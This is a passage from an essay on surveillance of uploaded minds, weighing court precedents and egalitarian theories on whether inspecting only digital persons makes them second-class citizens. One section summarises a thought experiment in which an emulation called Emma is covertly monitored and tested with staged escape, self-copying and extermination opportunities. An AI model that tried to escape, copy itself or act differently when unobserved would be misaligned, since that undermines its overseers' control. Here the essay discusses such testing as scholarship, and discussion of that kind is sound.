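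The government in Mara's story inspects uploads every month. If it inspected this city's residents as often, and each month's errors fell on people at random, the decoder would wrongly flag about 460,000 people, nearly half the population, at least once in the first year. If the errors fell mostly on the same people, fewer residents would be wrongly flagged, but some would be flagged every month because their minds or jobs were unusual.

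Preparing to screen the city would mean collecting 16 hours of fMRI recordings from each of a million people, which would keep about 1,800 scanners running day and night for a year. Transferring decoders between people could greatly reduce the scanning needed, but everyone would still have to visit a scanner and cooperate once inside it, and the 20 plotters would have the strongest reason to refuse.

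Officials would have more ways to catch a false alarm about an upload than about a biological human. The National Research Council points out that doctors sometimes screen for disease with an imperfect test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Officials who suspected an upload could examine older snapshots of her or run copies of her, though both tests have weaknesses. With a biological suspect, they would have to rely on ordinary detective work.

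### The two Maras compared

The table compares what officials could learn about each Mara at the five levels of access, assuming 2026 methods for recording living brains.

| Level | Uploaded Mara | Biological Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Account and resource records | Payments, computer use and number of copies | Payments, phone records and travel |
| Boundary monitoring | Everything she sends or receives | Phone calls, messages and purchases, but few private conversations in person |
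| Snapshot | A complete copy of her mind | None |
| Decoded content | Potentially anything she remembers or thinks, if officials learn to interpret the snapshot | Fragments of what she hears, types or deliberately imagines in a scanner, if she cooperates |
| Experiments on a copy | As many as officials can afford | None |

The differences at the outer two levels are small and could become smaller, since a government could put microphones in every park. Several of the limits on decoding also look like engineering problems. Scanners may shrink, and transferring decoders between people may reduce the hours of training. Neither Jain nor Meta has found a point where more data stops improving accuracy. In both cases, though, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the recordings by the same factor again.

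Other limits may last longer. Methods that record from outside the skull all measure brain activity, so they can reveal a memory only while the person is recalling it. An upload's snapshot also contains the memories she is not thinking about. If nobody recorded a thought Mara had last Tuesday, it is gone unless she remembers it, but officials can rerun the upload's Tuesday from a snapshot and a log. Mara can also resist by thinking about something else. If the upload did this while officials took a snapshot, her memories would still be in the file.

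How long these limits last depends on how uploading works. If a full scan always destroys the brain, as present methods do, biological people will keep a strong natural protection for as long as they live. But the clinic in Mara's story scanned her brain without harming it. With that technology, officials could scan any biological citizen, keep the file and run copies of that person. Biological Mara's thoughts would then be private only if the law forbade the scan or scanning everyone cost too much.

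## When have governments watched one class of people more than others?

Mara's government inspects her upload and leaves Mara alone. Real governments have also made many rules that let them watch one class of people more than everyone else. None of these rules concerned uploads. Courts accepted some of the reasons officials gave for them and rejected others.

The reasons fall into four groups: what people have done, an activity they have chosen, their citizenship, and their race or religion. Four questions help to compare the cases:

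- Did the members choose to join the class?
- Can they leave it?
- Is membership evidence that a person is dangerous?
- Could the members vote for or against the government that watched them?

Extra surveillance is easier to defend if the people under it knowingly accepted it and can opt out later. Evidence of danger gives the public a reason for the rule other than dislike of the people it covers. Voters can also remove a government that goes too far, while people without a vote depend on others to do so.

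### Past conduct

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Judges decide whether it protects someone by asking whether society would accept that person's expectation of privacy as reasonable.

In *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the ban on unreasonable searches does not apply inside a prison cell. Palmer was serving sentences in Virginia for forgery, theft and bank robbery when two officers searched his cell and locker. They found a ripped pillowcase in a nearby bin, and the prison made him pay for it. He sued, claiming that one officer had searched his cell only to harass him. The justices reasoned that random searches are the best way to find drugs and weapons, and that prisoners have shown a "demonstrated proclivity" for crime. In the previous year and a half of records, prisoners had murdered more than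 120 fellow inmates. The justices said prisoners keep other rights, including religious worship, access to the courts and, unless prison security requires otherwise, freedom from racial discrimination.

Offenders on probation serve their sentences in the community and keep more privacy than prisoners. When a California court gave Mark Knights probation for a drug offence, he signed a condition that let any officer search him or his home at any time without a warrant. Three days later, someone set fire to an electricity transformer. A detective saw Knights's friend carry what looked like pipe bombs out of Knights's apartment, searched the apartment without a warrant and found a detonation cord and ammunition. In *United States v. Knights* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously approved the search. It held that police need only reasonable suspicion to search a probationer's home under such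 a condition, because Knights knew about the condition and because probationers are more likely than other citizens to break the law. The Court did not decide whether police could have searched him with no suspicion at all.

In *Samson v. California* (2006), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that police could search a parolee, someone finishing a sentence outside prison, solely because he was on parole. An officer had stopped Donald Samson as he was walking down a street with a woman and a child. The officer confirmed by radio that there was no warrant for Samson's arrest, but searched him anyway and found methamphetamine in a cigarette box. A judge sentenced Samson to seven years in prison. California forbade searches that were arbitrary or meant only to harass, and the six justices thought this was enough protection.

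The majority relied on statistics showing that parolees reoffend. California's attorney general had reported that 68 percent of adult parolees returned to prison, but only 13 percent returned for a new felony. The other 55 percent had violated their parole, which could mean travelling more than 50 miles from home without permission. Some of those violations were probably also crimes, and another researcher the justices cited found that 70 percent of the state's paroled felons reoffended within 18 months. Parolees were therefore more dangerous on average, but the 68 percent figure partly reflected the extra rules they had to follow.

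Justice Stevens, who dissented, called it circular for the majority to say that parolees could expect little privacy partly because California had told them so. By that logic, Stevens argued, a government could abolish privacy at home by announcing on television that police would no longer need warrants. The law professor Sherry Colb had made a similar complaint about the probation case in *The Ominous Implications of a Supreme Court Fourth Amendment Decision* (2002), arguing that warning people of an invasion of privacy does not make it less serious. Stevens also rejected the claim that parolees consent to these searches, since a prisoner who refused parole would stay in a cell where officers could search him anyway.

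DNA databases extend this surveillance to people who have not been convicted. Maryland police arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009, swabbed his cheek and matched his DNA to an unsolved 2003 rape. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), five U.S. Supreme Court justices approved the search as a routine part of booking a suspect, like taking fingerprints. The swab was quick and painless, and the laboratory tested only parts of his DNA that do not reveal genetic traits. Maryland had to destroy the sample if the suspect was not convicted.

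The four dissenters thought the majority had disguised an ordinary criminal investigation as identification. Justice Scalia said this explanation "taxes the credulity of the credulous", according to Courthouse News. Welty's *Supreme Court Upholds Taking DNA Upon Arrest* explains that the dissenters also predicted DNA collection would spread beyond serious offences, because the police need to identify everyone they arrest.

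British police used to keep DNA from innocent people. In 2001 they took samples from two people in Sheffield, Michael Marper and an eleven-year-old known as S. Prosecutors dropped the case against Marper and a court acquitted S., but the police could keep the samples permanently, even if people in this position asked for them to be destroyed, according to ECHR Blog's *DNA Retention Struck Down* (2008). In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this violated the right to respect for private life. They objected to the power's "blanket and indiscriminate" nature, according to New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2008). In a passage quoted by the Council of Europe, they also worried about stigma, because the police were treating people entitled to the presumption of innocence like convicted criminals. Parliament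 changed the rules in 2012.

The two DNA cases look opposed, but Maryland gave innocent people a way out of the database and Britain did not.

### A chosen business

Some people accept inspection by choosing a line of work. Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn where he dismantled cars, and New York let police inspect such yards without a warrant. When officers asked for his licence and his record of the cars he had bought, he had neither. They searched the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987), reasoning that people who enter a closely regulated industry expect less privacy at work. For such inspections to be lawful, the Court required that the state have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, that the inspections be necessary, and that the statute limit what inspectors can look at and when, so that it can substitute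 for a warrant.

The U.S. Supreme Court has kept the category of closely regulated industries small. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it listed only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which the city had required to show police their guest lists on demand.

These cases concern business premises and records, and do not give inspectors access to everyone on the premises. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), police searched a hotel guest's room after the clerk let them in, and the Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the right to refuse belonged to the guest.

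### Citizenship

American law gives foreigners abroad much less privacy than it gives Americans. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, intelligence agencies can order US communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be outside the country. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, but not each target. For most other surveillance under the Act, officials must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

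US agencies had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government defends the programme as useful, saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The legal argument for treating foreigners differently is older. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Fourth Amendment protects "the people", meaning members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country.

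Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. The court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the agencies may use that approval until it expires. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In November, the attorney general and the heads of the intelligence services asked Congress to restore the law. They wanted a vote before January because the incoming Democratic majority would probably add stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in its annual defence bill.

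The dispute in Congress is mainly about Americans. When a target abroad writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation, and the FBI can then search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant. The FBI ran about 119,000 such searches in 2022 and about 7,400 in 2025. In February 2025 a federal judge became the first to hold that these searches require a warrant, and the case was on appeal in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Reformers in Congress want to require a warrant by law, but only for searches about Americans, so officials could still search a foreigner's messages without one.

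Britain's highest court was less willing to accept a rule based on nationality. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them, often because they might face torture at home. In *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), eight of nine judges in the House of Lords ruled for the detainees. Most of the eight reasoned that the government was managing the same threat from some British citizens without locking them up, so it could not show that it needed to lock up the foreigners. The detainees were also free to leave for any country that would accept them, and two did, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to release.

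The ruling did not cancel the law, but in 2005 Parliament replaced the law with control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews and electronic tags on both British and foreign suspects.

### Race and religion

In 1713, a year after an uprising of enslaved people, New York City's council ordered enslaved Black and Indigenous people over the age of fourteen to carry a lantern or lit candle in the streets after dark. Other residents could seize anyone who broke the rule. The council feared another revolt, and the light made enslaved people easy to see at night. The city renewed the rule in 1731.

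In 1892, Congress required Chinese labourers living in the United States to obtain a certificate of residence and allowed officials to deport those without one. A labourer who had missed the deadline for a good reason could stay only if at least one "credible white witness" confirmed that he had lived in the country when the law passed. In *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that every nation may expel foreigners as it sees fit, and that deportation is not a punishment. In dissent, Justice Brewer warned that a power aimed at the Chinese could be turned on other groups. Congress repealed the exclusion laws in 1943. The Senate formally expressed regret for them in 2011, and the House did so in 2012.

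After the September 2001 attacks, New York's police watched mosques, shops, schools and student groups in New Jersey. Muslims there sued, claiming that officers had chosen them only because of their religion. The city called the programme a legitimate response to terrorism. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the lawsuit to continue. The judges held that the government must meet a demanding standard when it singles out a religion, and that citing national security is not enough. They compared the programme to the treatment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, but did not rule on whether the police had broken the law. The city settled in 2018 and agreed not to conduct surveillance based on religion or ethnicity. In another case, a senior officer had testified that the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods had produced no terrorism leads in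 more than six years.

### The cases compared

| Group | Did they choose to join? | Can they leave? | Is membership evidence of danger? | Could they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US prisoners | They chose to commit a crime | When the sentence ends | Yes | In almost all states, no |
| Probationers and parolees in California | They chose to commit a crime | When the term ends | Yes, on average | Probationers could; parolees could not until 2020 |
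| Arrested people in DNA databases | No | In Maryland, if not convicted; in Britain, not until the rules changed | Weak evidence, since police suspected them | Adults could |
| Junkyard owners | Yes | Yes, by changing business | Some, since thieves sell cars to junkyards | Yes |
| Foreigners abroad under Section 702 | No | By moving to the United States | No, so agencies choose individual targets | No |
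| Foreign terrorism suspects in Britain | No | By finding another country to take them | No, since British suspects posed the same threat | Mostly no |
| Enslaved New Yorkers | No | Almost never | Only because they had good reason to revolt | No |
| Chinese labourers in the United States | They chose to immigrate | By leaving the country | No | No |
| Muslims in New Jersey | Some did | Only by giving up their religion | No | Not in New York City |

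Many of the Muslims whom New York City police watched in New Jersey were American citizens with full voting rights, but they could not vote for the mayor in charge of those police.

Courts upheld several of these rules, including the one against Chinese labourers, so winning in court is poor evidence that a government acted fairly. The rules for convicted criminals and regulated businesses still look the most defensible. People enter those classes through their own actions and can leave them. The rules that now look worst applied to people who had not chosen their class, could leave it only by giving up a great deal, and had no vote.

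### Mara's upload and the four questions

Mara chose to upload, and her upload remembers making the choice. But the clinic scanned Mara without harming her, so she kept her privacy, and the inspections fall on an upload who did not exist when she signed the form. Chalmers leaves open whether they are the same person, and if they are not, Mara agreed to the inspections on someone else's behalf. A copy made by a thief has even less claim to have chosen. Stevens's television example shows how little a government could justify by printing a warning about monthly inspections on the clinic's form. A patient who must upload or die has about as much choice as a prisoner offered parole.

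The upload cannot leave the class either. Mara still uses the body that the upload remembers having, and nobody knows how to put an uploaded mind into a new one. If her government allowed it, the upload might move her program to a country without the rule, as two of the Belmarsh detainees moved abroad. Otherwise the inspections will last as long as she does, which might be centuries, while a parolee's searches end after a few years.

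Being an upload is not evidence of danger in the way that a criminal conviction is. Nobody has crime figures for uploads, and Mara's upload starts out exactly as dangerous as Mara. If she later gained greater abilities, they might be a reason to watch her, but the reason would be what she can do, not that she is an upload.

A government that watched uploads more closely might soon have statistics that appeared to justify doing so. Officials who read every upload's thoughts each month would find criminal plans that they could not find among biological people. Uploads would then seem more criminal even if the two groups planned crimes equally often. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with parolees, whose rates of return to prison include people sent back for breaking rules that nobody else has to obey.

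The government that inspects uploads would also decide whether they could vote. It would have an excuse for refusing, because an upload could make a thousand copies of herself before an election. Without the vote, uploads would rely on biological people's opinions in court as well as in parliament, because the American test for privacy depends on what "society" is prepared to recognise as reasonable.

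### How far the precedents reach

*Samson* gives a substrate-based rule its clearest legal support, because the justices allowed police to search a man solely because of his legal status. But that status came from his conviction and unfinished sentence. The upload has committed no crime, so her position is closer to that of S. and Marper, whom the police treated like criminals although neither had been convicted.

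*Burger* supports inspecting the company that hosts the upload. The company's owners chose the business and can leave it, and hosting minds carries risks of cruelty and theft. Inspectors could check the company's security, its records and whether it has copied anyone without permission. However, the upload is more like a hotel guest than a car in a junkyard, and a hotel clerk cannot give the police permission to search a guest's room.

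Section 702 shows that a democracy can openly give one class of people less privacy for decades and debate only the effects on everyone else. Congress could treat uploads the same way. The upload's memories contain Mara's secrets, just as a foreign target's inbox contains messages from Americans. A reform modelled on the current proposals would require officials to get a warrant to search the upload's memories for information about Mara, but not for information about the upload.

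Existing surveillance powers might reach uploads more directly. According to the anoni.net article, a surveillance court can order Apple to hand over device backups. A snapshot of an upload would be stored on a company's servers much as a backup is. If Mara's government did not recognise her as a citizen and her server was abroad, officials might claim that an ordinary foreign intelligence law already covered her. The comparison is weak in other respects. The agencies choose their targets individually from billions of foreigners, whereas Mara's government inspects every upload. She also lives under its laws, works in its economy and remembers growing up in the country, so she has a strong claim to belong to the national community that the justices described in 1990.

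The Belmarsh case counts most heavily against the rule. The British government detained foreign suspects because immigration law made that convenient, and left equally dangerous citizens alone. Mara's government likewise inspects uploads because computers make it convenient, and leaves an equally dangerous virologist alone. If it can manage the risk from Mara with bank records, warrants and ordinary police work, it has to explain why the same methods are not enough for her upload. The judges did not need to find that ministers hated foreigners, so uploads could use the same argument against a government that wished them no harm.

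A government lawyer could answer that the comparison fails because Parliament could have detained British suspects and chose not to, while no official can read Mara's mind. He could say that the government inspects everyone it can. This is a better answer than the British government had in 2004, but it explains only why officials do not inspect Mara, not why they need to inspect the upload. It is also weak in Mara's country, where the clinic can already scan a living brain safely.

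No precedent lets officials see nearly as much as the rule does. Officers could read the letters in Palmer's cell, and the parolee had almost no protection against a search of his pockets, but officers could not read either man's thoughts. In *King*, the majority accepted a cheek swab partly because it revealed so little, and said that invasive surgery on a suspect might still require a warrant.

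## Does inspecting only digital persons make them second-class citizens?

Precedents cannot settle whether Mara's government has made her upload a second-class citizen, because no court has faced a rule like this one. Her lawyer could instead argue from principle, using four premises:

1. People with equal moral status have a claim to equal standing as citizens.
2. Being open to inspection lowers a person's standing.
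3. The government's rule opens only digital persons to inspection.
4. What a mind runs on does not, by itself, justify the difference.

If all four premises are true, the rule wrongly gives digital persons a lower standing than their fellow citizens. A defender of the rule could dispute one of the premises or offer another justification, such as that inspection protects uploads from abuse or that they agreed to it.

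### Are uploads the equals of biological citizens?

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination, uploads have the same moral status as biological people if they have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience". A companion principle, ontogeny non-discrimination, applies the same rule to beings who differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman write that the most critical function of such principles is to keep digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste" because they are machines.

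The principle covers only beings with the same experience, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that uploads are conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that such doubt is a poor excuse for mistreatment. For an emulation with a mature, humanlike mind, they think it reasonable to put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter about as much as an ordinary human's. Even a 1 percent risk of wronging someone so badly, they note, is far higher than the risks people let airlines and drinks companies impose on customers. These numbers are judgements. A small chance that the upload is a person is a good reason not to hurt her, but a government would probably want more confidence before giving her the vote.

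Moral status alone does not make anyone a citizen, because a foreigner matters as much as a citizen but cannot vote. The upload also needs a claim to membership. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider whether communities may favour their own members, as most states do. They argue that this would not exclude digital minds who already belong to the community's social life, for example as administrators, advisers or factory workers. People may have closer ties to these minds than to strangers on the other side of the world. The same reasoning would apply to Mara's upload.

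### Three accounts of lower standing

Inspection does not always lower a person's standing. Airline passengers walk through scanners, and governments investigate people's private lives before trusting them with secrets. These cases differ from inspecting only uploads, because every passenger is scanned and officials who pass the vetting gain rank. Whether monthly inspection lowers the upload's standing depends on what standing consists of.

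The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes distributive egalitarians, who want people to have equal shares of some good, from relational egalitarians, who want communities whose members treat one another as equals. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) defends the relational view against theorists who think equality aims to compensate people for bad luck. If privacy of thought were just another good distributed by luck, the upload might have nobody to blame for lacking it, since skulls happen to hide thoughts and computers do not. But Anderson's target is oppression, "which by definition is socially imposed". The inspection is socially imposed because the upload's government decided to read her mind, even though nobody decided that computers should be easier to read than brains.

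Anderson holds that two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other. In her view, a group has second-class citizenship if the institutions of civil society, such as shops, schools and telephone networks, exclude it or discriminate against it because of a social identity, even if its members have all their political rights. Giving uploads the vote would therefore not be enough to prevent second-class citizenship.

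Anderson also argues that equals need private spaces to form relationships, many of which work only without outside scrutiny. She therefore calls homelessness, which leaves a person with only public places to live, "a condition of profound unfreedom". An inspected upload is in a similar position. A friend having an affair, or a colleague thinking of reporting his employer, would be wiser to confide in Mara than in the upload, who would lose their trust without having done anything to deserve it.

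Anderson asks for equality only in some things. Citizens need the same number of votes, but only enough literacy to take part in society, and some may read much better than others. If privacy of thought is like literacy, biological people could have more of it than uploads, provided uploads had enough. A monthly search of everything an upload remembers would leave her far too little, while a yearly check that nobody was holding her prisoner might leave enough. In politics, however, privacy of thought is more like a vote, because what matters is how much one side has compared with the other. If officials could read the plans of a party led by uploads but not those of its rivals, the party would be at a disadvantage however much privacy its leaders had left.

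The political theorist Judith Shklar gives a second account, which concerns a citizen's standing in the eyes of the public. According to *Rhetorical Slavery, Rhetorical Citizenship*, Neuman's review of her 1991 book *American Citizenship*, the book's central claim is that when Americans vote and work, they exercise rights that mark their status as citizens. Shklar thought people who had been denied these rights understood their value best. Neuman notes that Shklar meant this as an account of the United States, not of every country.

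If Mara's government let the upload vote and work, she would keep both marks of citizenship, and on a strict reading of Shklar she would not be second-class. Inspection would still damage both. Officials who decoded her memories could learn how she voted, so she would have no secret ballot. An employer with trade secrets, a law firm with clients or a newspaper with confidential sources would hesitate to hire someone whose memories went to the government every month.

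Sunstein's *The Anticaste Principle* (1994) offers a related test that covers disadvantage more broadly. He argues that social and legal practices should not turn "highly visible and morally irrelevant differences" into systemic social disadvantage without a very good reason. In a later essay, *Affirmative Action, Caste, and Cultural Comparisons*, he connects this idea to the US Constitution, whose equality principle he reads largely as a ban on second-class citizenship. He concedes that existing constitutional doctrine fits this reading "far from perfectly".

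The upload's case easily meets part of Sunstein's test, because the state would always know she was an upload, even if a caller might not. Whether the disadvantage is systemic depends on how many areas of life it affects. Sunstein is concerned with groups that are disadvantaged in many areas, and a single kind of search is only one disadvantage. If inspection also made uploads lose jobs, friendships and a secret ballot, it would start to look like a caste system.

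The third account is about power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if she lives under someone else's unchecked power, which he calls domination. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could turn cruel and nobody would stop him. Anderson likewise writes that equals "do not live at the mercy of others' wills".

Suppose the officials delete each month's snapshot without decoding it. If the upload's friends learned of this, they might start to confide in her again. But she would still be dominated if only the officials' good character stopped them from reading the file, blackmailing her or running a frightened copy of her. An independent judge, criminal penalties for misuse and a right to sue would all reduce the officials' power over her. On this account, the limits on the officials matter more than how much they read.

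Domination is a better explanation of why inspection is bad than of why unequal inspection is worse. If officials inspected Mara on the same terms, they would dominate both women. The inequality matters because it weakens the checks on inspection, since voters whom the government will never inspect have little reason to demand strong limits.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad describe a case close to an upload's. In their story, set in 2080, a company named OpenMind builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not an upload of any one person. For several million subjective years (years as she would experience them), her thinking is too disordered to be useful. When she becomes coherent, safety regulations require the company to test her. Engineers trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, then give her false opportunities to copy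 herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. After another ten million subjective years, which take slightly less than two calendar years, customers can start hiring her.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and surveillance. The engineers monitor her behaviour and her thoughts. They usually keep this from her to learn how she acts and thinks when she believes nobody is watching, so she has not consented. They might eventually shape her into someone who would consent if they told her, but her agreement would rest on the earlier deception and brainwashing. Bradley and Saad conclude that the surveillance probably wrongs her in the way an extreme totalitarian state would harm its citizens by constantly watching what they do and think.

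This argument relies more on the reader's reaction to the comparison than on a theory of privacy. It is also hard to tell how much of that reaction comes from the surveillance, since Emma suffers nine other wrongs too. Mara's upload is a cleaner test, because nobody owns her, lies to her about where she is or rewrites her values.

These differences make the government's rule harder to justify than OpenMind's monitoring. Engineers cannot know what Emma will value until they finish making her, so they have a reason to watch her mind as it develops. Bradley and Saad themselves write that surveillance seems integral to aligning her with human values. The upload already has an adult character that Mara's friends and colleagues have known for years.

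In other respects the upload is better off. She knows about the inspections, and officials read her thoughts without changing them. But because she knows, she may try to suppress any angry thought that might look suspicious at the end of the month, a burden Emma does not have.

Emma cannot vote, own property or sign a contract, so she has no civic standing for the surveillance to lower. The company still wrongs her as a person. The upload can also complain that her own state has lowered the civic standing it is supposed to protect. She can demand the state's reasons, campaign against the rule and take the government to court. Bradley and Saad's comparison with a totalitarian state therefore fits the upload better than Emma.

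### Is the substrate a good enough reason?

The government could try to escape the third premise by rewriting its rule to let officials inspect any mind they are able to read. The new rule would not mention digital persons, but it would help digital persons very little. Similarly, a law that lets police watch anyone in a public place applies to everybody, but it exposes a homeless person all day and a homeowner only when she goes out.

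A better defence is that uploads and biological people are in different situations. Bostrom and Shulman agree that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. They suggest that a life-saving treatment should perhaps go to a younger patient over an older one, because she would benefit more, and that parents can owe more to their own children than to other people's. They would allow a state to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, and to set different rules on reproduction for digital minds because copying them is so easy. They also accept that non-discrimination principles may need limits to win broad political support.

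A government lawyer could add ease of inspection to this list. Bostrom and Shulman do not explain there how to tell a good reason for different treatment from a bad one. In a reply beneath an online critique, *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a commenter who is apparently one of the two describes the document as a working outline from "an abandoned book project".

Their earlier paper does offer a test, which is whether people could endorse the same rule for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably then limit reproduction to keep welfare systems from going bankrupt. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably change to stop people from winning elections by creating the most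 voters. Limits on copying digital minds therefore pass the test.

To apply the test to inspection, suppose some biological people are born with a harmless condition that lets a nearby antenna record their thoughts. Their government orders them to report to a police station every month so that officers can search the recordings, while their neighbours stay at home. Most people would probably object and think the government should help those with the condition block the antennas. A special rule can solve a problem that easy copying creates for others, such as a rigged election, but having thoughts that are easy to read harms nobody else and only makes a search easier.

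It can sometimes be fair to scrutinize one group more closely because doing so is cheaper. Many tax authorities know what salaried workers earn, because employers report it, and know much less about people who are paid in cash. This does not make salaried workers second-class citizens. But everyone has the same duty to pay tax, and the authorities learn only a few figures about salaried workers, whereas the upload's government learns everything she remembers. Saving money is a weak excuse for taking away her friends' trust and the secrecy of her vote.

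The lawyer might also mention abilities that uploads could gain, but those would be a reason to watch the people who had them, not all uploads. Shulman and Bostrom accept that duties towards a digital mind may differ if its constitution is very unlike a human's, but say this does not apply to whole brain emulations. The day after the scan, Mara's situation and her upload's are about as similar as two people's could be.

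### Protecting uploads from abuse

Bostrom and Shulman's argument from hidden cruelty is the best reason to look inside an upload's mind. Someone who controlled an upload's computer could edit her to tell every visitor she was happy, and an inspector who only interviewed her would not discover the cruelty. Bradley and Saad observe that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is different from an incentive to prevent her suffering.

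This argument justifies inspection for the upload's benefit, which would look very different from the government's rule. A child protection officer may visit a home and talk to a child, but he does not search her diary for evidence that she has been shoplifting. If the government were reading the upload's mind only to protect her, it could promise by law never to use anything it found against her, but it could not make that promise while searching for plans to build a weapon.

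The upload is also an adult. If Mara were living with a violent husband, officials could offer her help, but they could not search her home every month against her will. Anderson thinks egalitarians should be able to give non-paternalistic reasons for what they guarantee to citizens. A government could let the upload ask for an inspection whenever she wanted one. She could also use a safeguard that Bostrom and Shulman suggest, in which an earlier saved state of a mind approves or vetoes later changes to it. That would catch a host who had edited her to be content. But somebody would have to store the earlier version securely, and it would have to be woken to review the changes.

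Inspection can also protect an upload from domination, since it limits what the owner of her computer can do to her. However, it gives officials access to her mind. She is better off only if other people can check the officials more effectively than anyone could check the owner.

### Did the upload consent?

A defender of the rule might say that nobody forced Mara to upload. Even if the upload is the same person who signed the clinic's form, philosophers disagree about how much her signature justifies. Luck egalitarians, whom Anderson criticises, distinguish brute luck, which people could not have avoided, from option luck, which results from their own choices. They accept inequalities that arise from adults' voluntary choices. On their view, a person who uploads despite knowing about the inspections is like someone who knowingly moves to a high-tax city.

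Inspection is a condition the government attached to uploading, not a natural result of it. If the government made newlyweds let police read their post, the fact that couples still married would not make the law fair. The government has to justify the condition before people's acceptance of it can count in the rule's favour.

Anderson goes further, arguing that domination violates a person's freedom even if she consented to the relationship or entered it by contract. She also rejects what she calls starting-gate theories, which give everyone an equal start but then let people permanently lose their equal standing through a bad choice. Her own theory guarantees the conditions of equal standing for life, so a person could not forfeit them by signing a clinic's form.

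Bradley and Saad raise two more difficulties about consent. First, doctors want much stronger evidence of consent for donating a kidney to a stranger than for a routine treatment, because the donor bears the harm and someone else gets most of the benefit. A search for weapons plans is similar, since it mainly benefits other people. Second, consent has to last, and a person whose mind changes greatly may no longer agree to what she once accepted. Uploads could be allowed to withdraw their consent, but one who was planning an attack would be the first to do so, and the searches would then find very little. Making the inspections voluntary would defeat their purpose, so the government needs a justification that works for people who refuse.

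Copying makes consent even less reliable as a guide. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Suppose that companies bidding for secret government work prefer uploads who don't mind inspection, and one such upload makes 100,000 copies of himself. A survey might then find that most uploads approve of the rule. Their answers could all be sincere, but the majority would reflect one man's opinion, repeated by his copies.

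### Digital persons who never chose

Some digital persons will have no earlier life in which to consent. Suppose Mara's upload and another upload create a child, Jonah, who has never had a biological body or signed a form at a clinic. Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the way he came into existence does not reduce his moral status. If officials inspect him because of what his mind runs on, he inherits a lower standing from his parents, much as people inherit a caste.

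The government might reply that it would never have allowed digital children without inspections, so Jonah is better off than if he had not existed. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of OpenMind, which could say that Emma's life is good on balance and that it would realistically not have created her otherwise. They answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: if he stole $1,000 from a colleague, he could not justify the theft by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise. Benefiting someone does not usually entitle you to wrong her. Biological children owe their existence to their parents, but parents still cannot sign away the privacy their children will have as adults.

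A company could try to avoid the problem by designing new minds that like being inspected. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious spacecraft, Sun Probe, whose makers give it a joyful desire to plunge into the sun for science. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* contains a broader version of this challenge. It traces ideas such as consent and the badness of belonging to a subordinate caste to a world of humans and other animals that evolved to resent coercion. A mind whose makers selected its motives might not resent coercion, but it might suffer terribly from something a human would barely notice. For example, a program trained to post political propaganda might experience being silenced as being unable to breathe.

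This is a good reason not to assume that every digital person would mind inspection as much as Mara would. A mind made from scratch might be indifferent to it or find it unbearable. The challenge is weaker for uploads, who start out with human motives, and for Jonah if his mind was modeled on his parents' minds.

If digital persons were designed to like being inspected, their liking it would prove little about whether the inspection was fair. Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging such designs by asking how people would view similar attempts to shape the preferences of human children, and they expect that genetically engineering specific dispositions would be controversial. If a government engineered children to enjoy police searches, their enjoyment would not excuse the searches. The children would also be easy to exploit, because they would be less likely to complain if an officer misused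 what he found.

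## Do the greater abilities of digital minds justify inspecting them more?

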